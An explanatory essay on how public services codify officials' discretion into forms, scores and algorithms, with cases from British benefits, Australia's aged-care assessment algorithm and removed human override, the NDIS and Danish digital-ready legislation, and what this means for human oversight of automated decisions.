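# Turning public-service judgment into procedure, and what it does to human oversight of AI

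## Discretion in public services and what it means to codify it

Public officials make decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant keeps a benefit, whether a pupil moves up a year, or how large a fine a driver pays. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a particular case. Codification means turning that judgment into written rules, forms, scores or targets that another person or a machine can follow. Governments have long codified official judgment, partly to save money and partly to protect citizens from arbitrary officials. Since the 1960s they have handed a growing share of the codified work to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or recommends decisions about people using fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model.

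One worry about this history is that codified work is easier to hand to machines, and that codification and automation reduce the expertise of the people who used to do the work. Without that expertise, nobody would be able to catch the machine's errors. If this is right, a common safeguard for AI in government, a human who can overrule the system, gets weaker as the systems spread.

### A missed appointment

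In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, must attend interviews with a "work coach". Someone who misses one without a good reason can lose part of the payment. No statute defines a good reason. The Department for Work and Pensions' guidance for the officials who decide, *ADM Chapter K2*, instructs them to ask what a reasonable person with the same characteristics would have done in the same circumstances, and gives some examples.

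In one case, Jeremy missed a Wednesday interview because he had confused it with another appointment a week later. The other appointment did exist, but the official still found that he had no good reason for missing the interview. Ada missed hers because she had spent the day trying to stop the electricity company from cutting her off. She had three young children at home and an ex-husband who was behind on maintenance. The official accepted her explanation.

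Jeremy and Ada had both been attending regularly, and both forgot an appointment. The official held Jeremy's record against him, reasoning that after six months of fortnightly Wednesday mornings he should have known, but counted Ada's in her favour. A simple points formula would have to count regular attendance either for both of them or against both, or include enough other facts to distinguish the two cases.

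Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018, a job seeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they are capable of meeting the requirements, the job seeker enters a "penalty zone". There the first penalty costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. A person still judges whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. But according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), once an official had recorded the third failure in the penalty zone, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

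In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the section on cancellation, so that officials could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment and came in later the same day. But nobody changed the software, and 964 people lost their payments before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. No official had asked whether cancellation was the right response in their cases.

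### Why frontline workers have discretion

The standard account of people like Ada's official comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He used the term "street-level bureaucrats", or more plainly "frontline workers", for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines, added together, effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

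Lipsky gave three reasons why public services don't simply replace discretion with better instructions. Some situations are too complicated, and a police officer cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the particular person, since the public wants judges to weigh the circumstances of an offence and teachers to see what a given child could do. Finally, discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker. Lipsky thought this helped to make the welfare state legitimate, a benefit separate from the quality of decisions.

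Adding rules does not reliably remove discretion. Lipsky described American welfare regulations as so encyclopedic and so often changed that staff could enforce them only selectively. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to racially integrate its projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep the better projects for elderly white tenants told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Amid the chaos, they could also help someone just by finding that person's file.

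Doctors in American veterans' hospitals also bent a rule, with a more sympathetic motive. They could treat outpatients only ahead of an expected admission, so they recorded outpatients as awaiting admission. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. Discretion served patients here, though it had served segregation in the previous case, and Lipsky did not excuse the agencies he studied.

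Lipsky thought that people had to stay in the work. In 1980 he wrote that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", which is a claim about what the public will accept. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) quotes a stronger claim, about what is possible, from the 2010 edition of his book: services need "human judgment that cannot be programmed and which machines cannot substitute".

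### Rules, standards and tacit knowledge

Lawyers call a test like "good reason" a standard, and contrast it with a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an official or a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. How much detail a law contains is a separate question, since a rule can be one number or a thousand pages. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again distinguished detail from timing.

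Because rule-makers write before they know the facts, a rule will usually cover some conduct it shouldn't (over-inclusive) and miss some it should cover (under-inclusive). More detail can reduce the misfit but makes the rule longer.

Much codification falls between the two. In *The Social Security (Work-focused Interviews) Regulations 2000*, British ministers listed matters for officials to take into account, such as a literacy difficulty or a medical appointment that the person could not reasonably have moved. Officials still had to weigh them. *Fail to attend*, a guide for Universal Credit staff, goes further and includes a table of acceptable good reasons.

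There may be a limit to how far discretion can be codified. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that skilled people know things they cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how, or believes a wrong explanation. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

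Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole they form. If a pianist focuses on her fingers instead, her performance breaks down. Analysis can identify some of these details, and Polanyi accepted that this helps in training. But a learner who has mastered every detail still has to discover how to combine them, so medical students cannot learn diagnosis from textbooks alone and have to practise it under a teacher.

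Polanyi drew his examples of tacit knowledge from skills, crafts and sciences. If his account also applies to public services, a form can record only some of what an experienced caseworker notices, and newcomers can acquire the skill only by deciding cases. Polanyi showed that tacit knowledge exists, but not that any particular caseworker has it. An official's confident feeling about a claimant may be tacit knowledge or prejudice.

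### From street level to system level

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how computers changed two Dutch services and divided the change into three stages.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computers | Keeping records | Assessing cases | Running the whole process |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
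| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Law | Open | Detailed, little discretion | Detailed, no discretion in execution |

Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of their applicants. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers, at first to store data and print decisions. Printing decisions from templates required fixed categories of decision, which allowed staff to assess more cases by a standard method. That method determined exactly which information the department had to collect.

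By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, although they remained formally responsible for it. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the data from forms, and students reached a human decision-maker only by filing an objection. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear as well.

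The handling of speeding offences changed faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning. Otherwise the case might go to a prosecutor, who could lower the fine or drop the case, and then might go to a judge. In 1990 the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate, a central agency sends a fixed fine, and nobody with legal training looks at the case unless the driver appeals. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine. The new law removed that chance, which makes the fixed fine an example of an over-inclusive rule.

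Some of the discretion that disappeared deserved to, because officials had used it arbitrarily. The grants officials gave girls less than boys on the ground that girls could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department turned down a student after seeing him arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis welcomed the end of this arbitrariness but warned of a new kind that comes from rigidity. They limited their claim to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and excluded teachers, health workers and judges. Even in these agencies, they expected laws with an if/then structure to be far easier to turn into software than laws that list interests for an official to weigh.

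*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updates this account by describing how agencies now work in chains. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the data go to the agency that pays child benefit, where software made 77% of the decisions in 2014. The result then goes to another agency, which pays a means-tested supplement. Software also decides about 90% of 11 million yearly tax returns, and other agencies use the resulting income figures. A mistake can therefore pass from one agency to the next. In these systems, staff sometimes could not delete a wrong entry and could only attach a note to it.

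The software largely determines which cases are left for people to handle, such as tax returns that trigger a fraud-risk rule or a child born abroad whose data nobody holds in digital form.

Someone still has to decide what a vague word in a statute means. In a system-level agency, a designer decides once for everybody, without meeting an applicant. The designers of the student-grant system built in one reading of the travel-expense provisions, and a court later rejected that reading. Zouridis and colleagues added two more groups with similar power: software developers who propose changes to running systems, and data analysts who look for patterns that mark a case as risky. Ministers and senior managers keep the formal authority to approve all these decisions.

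Frontline officials probably keep some discretion, since they can still shape an outcome by how they enter the facts, but researchers disagree about how much they keep. The common view, which De Boer and Raaphorst call the "curtailment thesis", is that automation reduces frontline discretion. They distinguish between the discretion an organisation grants, the discretion workers use, and the discretion workers believe they have. A new system need not change all three equally.

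### The argument in three links

The worry about expertise combines three claims, and any one could be false even if the others are true. Automation could erode skill even where nobody codified the work first. Staff could also lose their skill without harm to anyone if somebody else reliably catches the errors.

Codifying a task makes it easier to substitute a machine for some or all of the human work. The Dutch grants office fits this claim only loosely, because the computer came first and officials codified their work to suit it. Evidence that governments automate uncodified work just as readily would count against the claim. So would a language model that used Ada's account of her week to reach the decision experienced officials would, without a table of acceptable reasons.

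**Deskilling** happens when people lose a skill, or newcomers never acquire it, because their work no longer exercises it. If Polanyi was right about how people learn, a clerk who only types in forms will not learn to recognise an implausible income. The claim would be doubtful if staff from heavily codified offices judged cases unaided as well as staff from offices with wide discretion, or if judgment improved once software had taken over the routine cases and left people more time for the hard ones. Some offices may also have had little expertise to lose, since officials who cut a girl's grant because she could sew were using discretion but little skill.

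Without expertise, nobody catches the machine's errors. Oversight capacity is the ability of people in an institution to notice that a system is wrong, show why, and get the decision changed. An institution can have one of these abilities and lack another. A caseworker with the tacit knowledge Polanyi described may notice that a decision is wrong but be unable to show it. The Dutch driver with a photograph of the missing sign can show the error, but no official has the power to override the fine (replace it with a different decision). An appeals officer may have that power but never hear of the errors that nobody appeals.

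Errors that claimants, auditors or courts expose without any casework experience would count against the word "nobody". The judges who rejected the travel-expense formula, for example, had presumably never worked in a grants office. Despite such cases, it could still be true that fewer errors come to light and that they do so later. A finding that experienced staff accept a machine's wrong answers as often as novices do would refute even this weaker claim.

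## How judgment becomes a form, a score and a decision

Agencies codify judgment mainly with structured forms, scoring instruments, case-management software and performance targets. The instrument scores the answers on the form, the software determines the order of the work, and managers set targets for what the software counts. Each stage passes on only some of the information about the person. Staff who know what the next stage requires adjust what they enter.

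### Forms

A structured form replaces an official's own account of a case with questions somebody chose in advance. Suppose Jeremy and Ada, the two British claimants who missed appointments, had filled in a form with boxes for illness, transport, childcare, forgetting and "other". Both had forgotten, so both could truthfully have ticked the same box. The decision-maker would have learned about the electricity company only if Ada or her work coach had written about it under "other".

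English children's services had a similar problem with the Common Assessment Framework, a standard form that teachers, health visitors and others completed about children who might need help. Sue White, Chris Hall and Sue Peckover studied its use in *The Descriptive Tyranny of the Common Assessment Framework* (2009). The form sorted information under headings such as the child's development and the parents' capacity, which made it hard to tell a family's story in order. Staff still made strategic and moral choices about whether and when to complete a form and how to word it.

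Forms also record things that a free-form account would miss. An official who is tired or dislikes a claimant still has to ask about childcare, and someone hearing an appeal can later see what the official asked.

### Scores

A scoring instrument turns answers into numbers and combines them. Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for disabled people, is a simple example. Under regulations from 2013, officials consider ten daily-living activities and choose one statement for each. For cooking, a person who needs an aid to make a simple meal scores 2 points, one who needs supervision or assistance scores 4, and one who cannot prepare and cook food at all scores 8. The official adds up the points, and a person with a total of 8 gets the standard rate, while one with 12 gets the higher rate.

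Someone with three 2-point difficulties therefore gets nothing for daily living, while someone with four gets a weekly payment. Those four small difficulties also count the same as being wholly unable to cook, however much time they take or pain they cause, and the total doesn't show the reasons behind it.

Choosing which statement applies still requires judgment, because a person counts as able to do something only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. Each of these tests is a standard, in Kaplow's sense, within a rule.

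Designers check an instrument for validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure) and reliability (whether it gives the same result when different people use it on the same case). An instrument can be reliable without being valid, as when every official gives Ada the same wrong score.

Once officials know how the points work, they can also choose the result they want and adjust the answers to produce it. In the 1990s Colombia began to ration social programmes with a poverty score calculated from household interviews. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that after local officials obtained the formula, scores suddenly bunched on the eligible side of the threshold. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Other officials might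 do the same out of sympathy, like the doctors in veterans' hospitals who recorded outpatients as awaiting admission.

### Case-management software and targets

Case-management software adds a fixed sequence. In the 2000s English local authorities adopted the Integrated Children's System, in which social workers recorded each case in a series of linked electronic forms and generally had to finish one before starting the next. They had seven working days to complete an initial assessment. A fixed sequence suits cases that develop in the expected order, but it leaves no good place to record a second visit that changes the meaning of the first.

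Karen Broadhurst and colleagues watched teams work under these deadlines and described the results in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (2010). Some staff sent referrals back with a request for more information, or directed families to another agency. Others categorized cases quickly, after little contact with the child. In 2011 Eileen Munro, who reviewed child protection for the government, recommended abolishing the separate initial assessment and its deadline.

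Software of this kind also records when staff finish each step, so managers can count completed steps. A performance target is a number that managers use to judge staff or whole organisations. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau found that interviewers at an American state employment agency hurried through interviews when supervisors counted them, and concentrated on the people who were easiest to place when supervisors counted placements.

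The psychologist Donald Campbell used Blau's agency as an example in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), where he set out what is now called Campbell's law. Under this law, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the work it was meant to monitor.

Staff can corrupt a number by recording something false, as in Colombia, or by changing what they do, as in the employment agency Blau studied. An auditor who checked that agency's records would have found nothing wrong, because the placements had really happened. Designers often build automated models from an agency's old records, and they may mistake the effects of a target for facts about the clients.

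A target can still do more good than harm, despite the pressure Campbell's law describes. When English ministers threatened to dismiss hospital managers over long waits, waiting times fell compared with Scotland, which had no such policy. Carol Propper and colleagues reported this in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008).

### How Australia built an aged-care algorithm

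Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool combines a form, a set of scores and a decision. An assessor interviews an older person who wants help at home and enters the answers in a structured digital form. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight levels of continuing support, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year, under the Support at Home programme. It can instead assign them to a more basic programme or find them ineligible. A separate algorithm sets their priority on the waiting list.

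The tool grew out of a royal commission, which recommended in 2021 that the government replace its two assessment programmes with a single process. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe a three-month trial that began in April 2023, mainly to collect data for the classification system. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments with the new form, recording the results of clinical tests, answers to other questions and the services they recommended.

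The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were fit for this purpose. The reviewers found that fewer than 3% of participants, at most 660 people, had completed any one of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression. They thought this was probably because most participants had not met the criteria for using the scales. Assessors had also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. A model can learn less about groups for whom it has little data, which may have included people with dementia. The reviewers still expected the data to be a rich source if the department could develop a robust model.

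Their opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it affected anyone's money. They wrote that the possibility of a human still making the final decision was an important consideration in their review. They had not examined the model, and whether it would work well enough to remove the human was outside their scope.

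The government decided to end overrides without waiting for a trial period. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the decision dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The government delivered that budget in May 2024, and the department had planned to start using the classification system in July.

The finished algorithm has three layers. The first accounts for what people can do for themselves, and the second for how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help. It uses regression equations, in which each factor has a weight that analysts estimate from past cases.

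Regression partly solves the problem of tacit knowledge. Assessors don't have to explain how they weigh a bad hip against a recent bereavement, because analysts can estimate the weights from many cases, as long as the forms record both facts and the assessors' conclusions. But a fact that no question covers gets no weight, however much experienced assessors care about it.

### The end of the override

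Until November 2025, assessors who disagreed with the algorithm could recommend a different level. On 31 October, the day before a new Aged Care Act took effect, the department issued a new edition of the assessors' manual and prepared notes for phone calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept its result for continuing help at home. If the algorithm put someone at level 5, the assessor could not recommend level 6. The notes made no exception for First Nations people, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests when filling in the form.

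Under the Act, a human official called an assessment delegate still decides each person's level, but has to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department held that these criteria allowed only the level the algorithm had produced. Dutch officials were in much the same position in the early 1980s, when they were formally responsible for student grants that a computer had proposed.

The override button stayed in the software, which prompts anyone who uses it to give a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor how the button was used and, as part of managing their contracts, raise any use that did not fit the guidance, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach". The five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

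The number of overrides thus became a measure of performance, and organisations had a commercial reason to keep it low. Campbell's law applies here, since using a measure to judge performance tends to distort it. The department could have learned from overrides where experienced assessors thought the algorithm was wrong. With this incentive in place, a low number might mean that the algorithm is usually right or that assessors have given up objecting.

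The department's officials expected resistance. In their prepared answers, they included the objection "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and the question of how anyone will know that the algorithm is correct. They suggested replying that assessors exercise judgment when they fill in the form, for which they can use 11 clinically validated tests, and that the algorithm is based on more than 22,000 assessments. In another answer, they stressed equity, saying that people with similar characteristics and needs would get the same funding.

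Assessors need skill to complete the form. Someone who says she manages in the shower may be proud or afraid of losing her home, and an experienced nurse may notice this where a questionnaire would not. But the nurse now judges only the individual items. In Polanyi's terms, she reports the details and the software combines them into a whole. If every answer is right but she thinks the combination is wrong, the form gives her no way to change it.

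The case for equity is stronger. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reported that the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, defended the changes by saying the previous system had misallocated A$4 billion. If human assessors gave very different amounts to people with the same needs, some older people went without help because of which assessor visited them. But errors under the old system do not show that the new one is accurate, and a fixed formula can give two people with different needs the same funding because it misses the difference.

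### Complaints and reviews

By February 2026 the dispute had reached Parliament. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care", a reference to the Robodebt scheme, and said that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm. Rae replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors, which workers disputed in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). Rae and the workers may have been talking about different things, because assessors still visit people and fill in the form but no longer choose the level of continuing support.

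By late March, about 800 people had formally requested a review. Media reports described people whose funding level fell after reassessment even though their needs had grown. Complaints about priority were as serious. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reported that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait that was acceptable under the algorithm. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reported that even an expert who had helped design the system was unhappy with it.

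The Aged Care Guide, an industry publication, gave these outcomes for requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either affirmed or altered. That rate can't be applied to all assessments, because people mostly seek a review when they have reason to think something has gone wrong. The total number of errors can't be inferred from the 800 requests either, because applicants are old, often ill, and have 28 days to apply in writing, so some errors may never be reviewed.

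It is also unclear how many of the 132 changes reflect a fault in the algorithm. The Rules tie each level to the algorithm's criteria, so a reviewer presumably has to change an answer in the form to change the level. If so, many of the successful requests would have involved a wrong input, such as a missed diagnosis, rather than a bad formula.

The department attributed wrong results to what assessors had entered. Ryan said this "missed the point". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objected that the department had forbidden assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blamed them for those mistakes. Wrong inputs do cause wrong results, and the department has procedures for correcting them. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days of a decision, and the government changed the rules on correcting errors in June 2026. Those procedures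 don't help someone whose form is accurate but whose result is unreasonable.

The rule against overrides also gives assessors a reason to adjust the answers. An assessor who believes that a man needs level 6 can record that he needs full help with dressing when he needs only some. The record will then overstate his needs, and the algorithm will appear to have classified him correctly. If many assessors did this, the department would see little disagreement and would revise the algorithm using misleading data.

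Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, and by early July the Senate had passed it, with the governing Labor Party voting against. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised a mechanism of his own.

### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's statement that month, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman had already addressed agencies' reluctance to question software in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), which drew on a man's complaint about his family's visas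 to explain why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) sets out the main findings. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they thought clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. The commission had wanted people to get plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms. It had also proposed a body to check how agencies automate decisions.

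The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official was describing the kind of model, a regression, which anyone with the equations could work through by hand. But the Ombudsman was describing what outsiders could see, and the Aged Care Rules spelled out only the first two layers and omitted the equations in the third.

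The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent specialists work out an assessment's result. Colombia's experience suggests that publication will also make it easier for assessors to choose answers that produce a particular level, because they can calculate the level in advance. But secrecy is a poor remedy, because it also prevents an honest assessor, or the older person, from showing where the formula went wrong.

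The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to the Aged Care Guide, senators had heard that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. This is compatible with the department's account, because assessors tried out the questions in 2023 and analysts then used the answers to build the algorithm, but this did not test the algorithm's decisions on new people.

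The Ombudsman's investigation supports the claim that assessors who noticed an error could not get the decision changed. It did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong one, so it does not show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors it overrules.

The Ombudsman recommended that delegates be able to substitute their own decision. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. A month later, a Senate committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* page lists terms of reference that also covered prices, financial hardship and the effects on hospitals. According to Yesil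 Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the committee's interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays, higher costs and premature admissions to hospitals and residential care.

The delays probably have other causes as well. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the override ended, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

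The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia plans to use a similar sequence in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Planners have traditionally assessed each person's evidence to decide what support was "reasonable and necessary". Under the new approach, an assessor will interview the person using I-CAN, a tool that scores how often and how intensively someone needs support in different areas of life. Software will then generate a budget from the assessment.

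This would change the planner's work more than the aged-care tool changed the assessor's. Planners used to consider particular items, such as a wheelchair or hours of help with meals, and add up their cost. With a computer-generated budget, the total comes first and the participant then decides how to spend it. This gives the participant more choice but makes mistakes harder to find, because there is no list of supports to check for omissions. In *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, Claudia Weisenberger (2026), a critic of the plan, argued that taking humans out of the process would damage people's lives.

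A 2026 government bill would go further and allow software to make evaluative judgments, which apply a standard such as "reasonable" and not only a fixed rule. In aged care, the government turned the standard into detailed criteria and then had software apply them. The bill could let an agency skip that step, so that whoever designs the system would decide what the standard means.

The Senate was debating the bill in mid-August, and SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported on 17 August that it was expected to pass that week with the opposition Coalition's support. The bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years.

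## Why codified work is easier to hand to a machine

The standard explanation of which work machines take over comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated each job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of difficulty. Calculating a pension from forty years of contributions is routine by this definition, but reading a scrawled cheque or driving through city traffic was not at the time, because nobody could write down how people do it. They took this point from Polanyi.

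### The task model

Autor and colleagues expressed the idea as an equation for output, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Q = (R + K)^(1−β) × S^β

R is routine labour, K is computing capital, S is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and K are added together, employers can replace routine workers with computers. They can't replace nonroutine workers this way, but those workers become more productive as routine work gets cheaper, much as a lawyer gets more done with a good search of past cases. When the price of computing falls, the wage for routine work falls too, and people move to nonroutine tasks.

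To test the model, the economists combined official US descriptions of what each occupation involves with workforce data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine and more nonroutine work. The change was concentrated in industries that were adopting computers quickly, and it had been small in the 1960s, before most of those industries had computers. It also happened within occupations, so it was not only a result of some jobs growing and others declining.

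This is good evidence that computers replace people in work that already follows rules, but weaker evidence that an employer can make work easier to automate by codifying it, because the economists did not study employers who had tried. They did mention cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify a signature. Banks had changed the task to suit the machine by asking customers for a card and a code instead. The Dutch government did something similar with speeding fines when it stopped considering whether a road sign was missing.

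In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) applied similar reasoning to public offices, sorting tasks by how much discretion they require. Issuing a parking ticket requires little, intervening in a domestic dispute requires more, and designing a new programme requires more still. They thought automation suited tasks with little discretion, but preferred software that advises an official where a task is less structured or data are scarce. They did not know how much discretion a task must involve before people do it better than software.

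They also gave a reason to automate that does not depend on explicit rules. If some officials decide much better than others, software might do better than the average official, even in work that requires judgment. An agency that followed this reasoning might automate some of its least codified work early, because officials with wide discretion probably differ the most.

### When automation pays

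Young and colleagues observed that automation is usually worthwhile only for large numbers of cases, because a system is expensive to design but cheap to run. A simple inequality makes this more precise. An agency that cares only about cost should automate when:

N·w > F + N·(c + e·L)

N is the number of cases the system will decide before the agency has to replace it, and w is the cost of a human decision, including the cost of human errors. F is the cost of specifying and testing the system, c is the cost of running it for one case, e is its error rate, and L is the average loss from an error.

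An invented agency has 50,000 cases to decide. Human decisions would cost $40 each, or $2 million in total. Software costs $2 a case to run and gets 4% of cases wrong, and each error costs $300. At first, specifying and testing the software would cost $3 million, because the agency would have to work out what its officials do with thousands of different stories. The agency then replaces "good reason" with a list of acceptable reasons, and the cost of specifying and testing falls to $0.8 million.

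| | Before codification | After codification, as measured | After codification, true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and testing (F) | $3.0m | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Error rate (e) | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Running costs and errors | $0.7m | $0.7m | $1.6m |
| Total cost of automation | $3.7m | $1.5m | $2.4m |
| Compared with human decisions at $2.0m | Loses $1.7m | Saves $0.5m | Loses $0.4m |

Codification makes automation worthwhile only if the measured error rate is right. Suppose auditors check only whether the software applied the list correctly to the facts on record, and find that it failed in 4% of cases. In another 6%, the software applied the list correctly but the record lacked a decisive fact, such as Ada's day on the phone to the electricity company. The true error rate is then 10%, and the agency believes it is saving $500,000 when it is losing $400,000. Automation stops saving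 money at an error rate of about 7.3%.

This comparison is fair only if w includes the cost of the same kind of error. A clerk who decides from the same incomplete record will make many of the same mistakes, which will raise the cost of a human decision above $40. Even at a 10% error rate, an automated decision costs $32, or $8 less than a human one, so the agency would recover its $0.8 million after 100,000 cases. Automation would lose money at any volume only if the error rate were above about 12.7%.

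Codification also makes work easier to hand to a less experienced person, who may be a cheaper choice than a machine. A clerk can check a list faster than an experienced official can weigh a story, and the agency may pay the clerk less. In the example, automation costs $30 a case after codification, once the agency spreads F over all 50,000 cases. If the list reduced the cost of a human decision to $25, the agency should keep the clerks.

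An agency may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared six state and county systems and concluded that the most important feature of their design was who bore the losses from errors. Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme, for example, deliberately placed those losses on the government. Suppose claimants in the invented agency bear $250 of every $300 loss. At the true error rate of 10%, the agency's own accounts would show a saving of $850,000, despite an overall loss of $400,000. Dedyaev adds that officials can easily count the money a system saves, but prevented harm is hard to show in a budget.

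Governments do handle large volumes of transactions. Vincent Straub and colleagues estimated in *AI for Bureaucratic Productivity* (2024) that British central government carries out about a billion transactions with citizens each year, through some 400 services. They classed 143 million of these as complex but repetitive, and 84% of that group, or about 120 million, as highly automatable. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. These figures measure technical potential, and whether automation would pay also depends on F, e and L. They also found that government services change often, so an agency may have to pay for a new specification before it has recovered the cost of the old one. This is a reason to automate general procedures that many services share.

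### Denmark writes laws for software

If codification reduces F, a government that wants automation has a reason to write its laws with software in mind. In Denmark, every party in parliament agreed in January 2018 that new legislation should be "digital-ready" from that July. Under the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, ministries should normally use objective criteria and unambiguous terms so that software can process cases fully or partly. They must also assess how each bill will work in practice, including its effects on IT systems, and explain any departure from the principles.

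*Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) gives an example of the drafting style, in which a law should say "more than 250 calendar days" a year instead of "most of the year". The new wording replaces a vague phrase with a number that a computer can check against a register. It also changes who qualifies, because someone with 200 days meets the old test in its ordinary sense but fails the new one.

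The parties wanted objective criteria only where these made sense and no professional discretion was necessary. They hoped that specialists would then have more time for difficult cases, such as those about a child's welfare. But according to Røhl and colleagues, the guidance for ministries encourages drafters to look for parts of discretionary work that they could rewrite as objective rules, for instance by analysing officials' past decisions.

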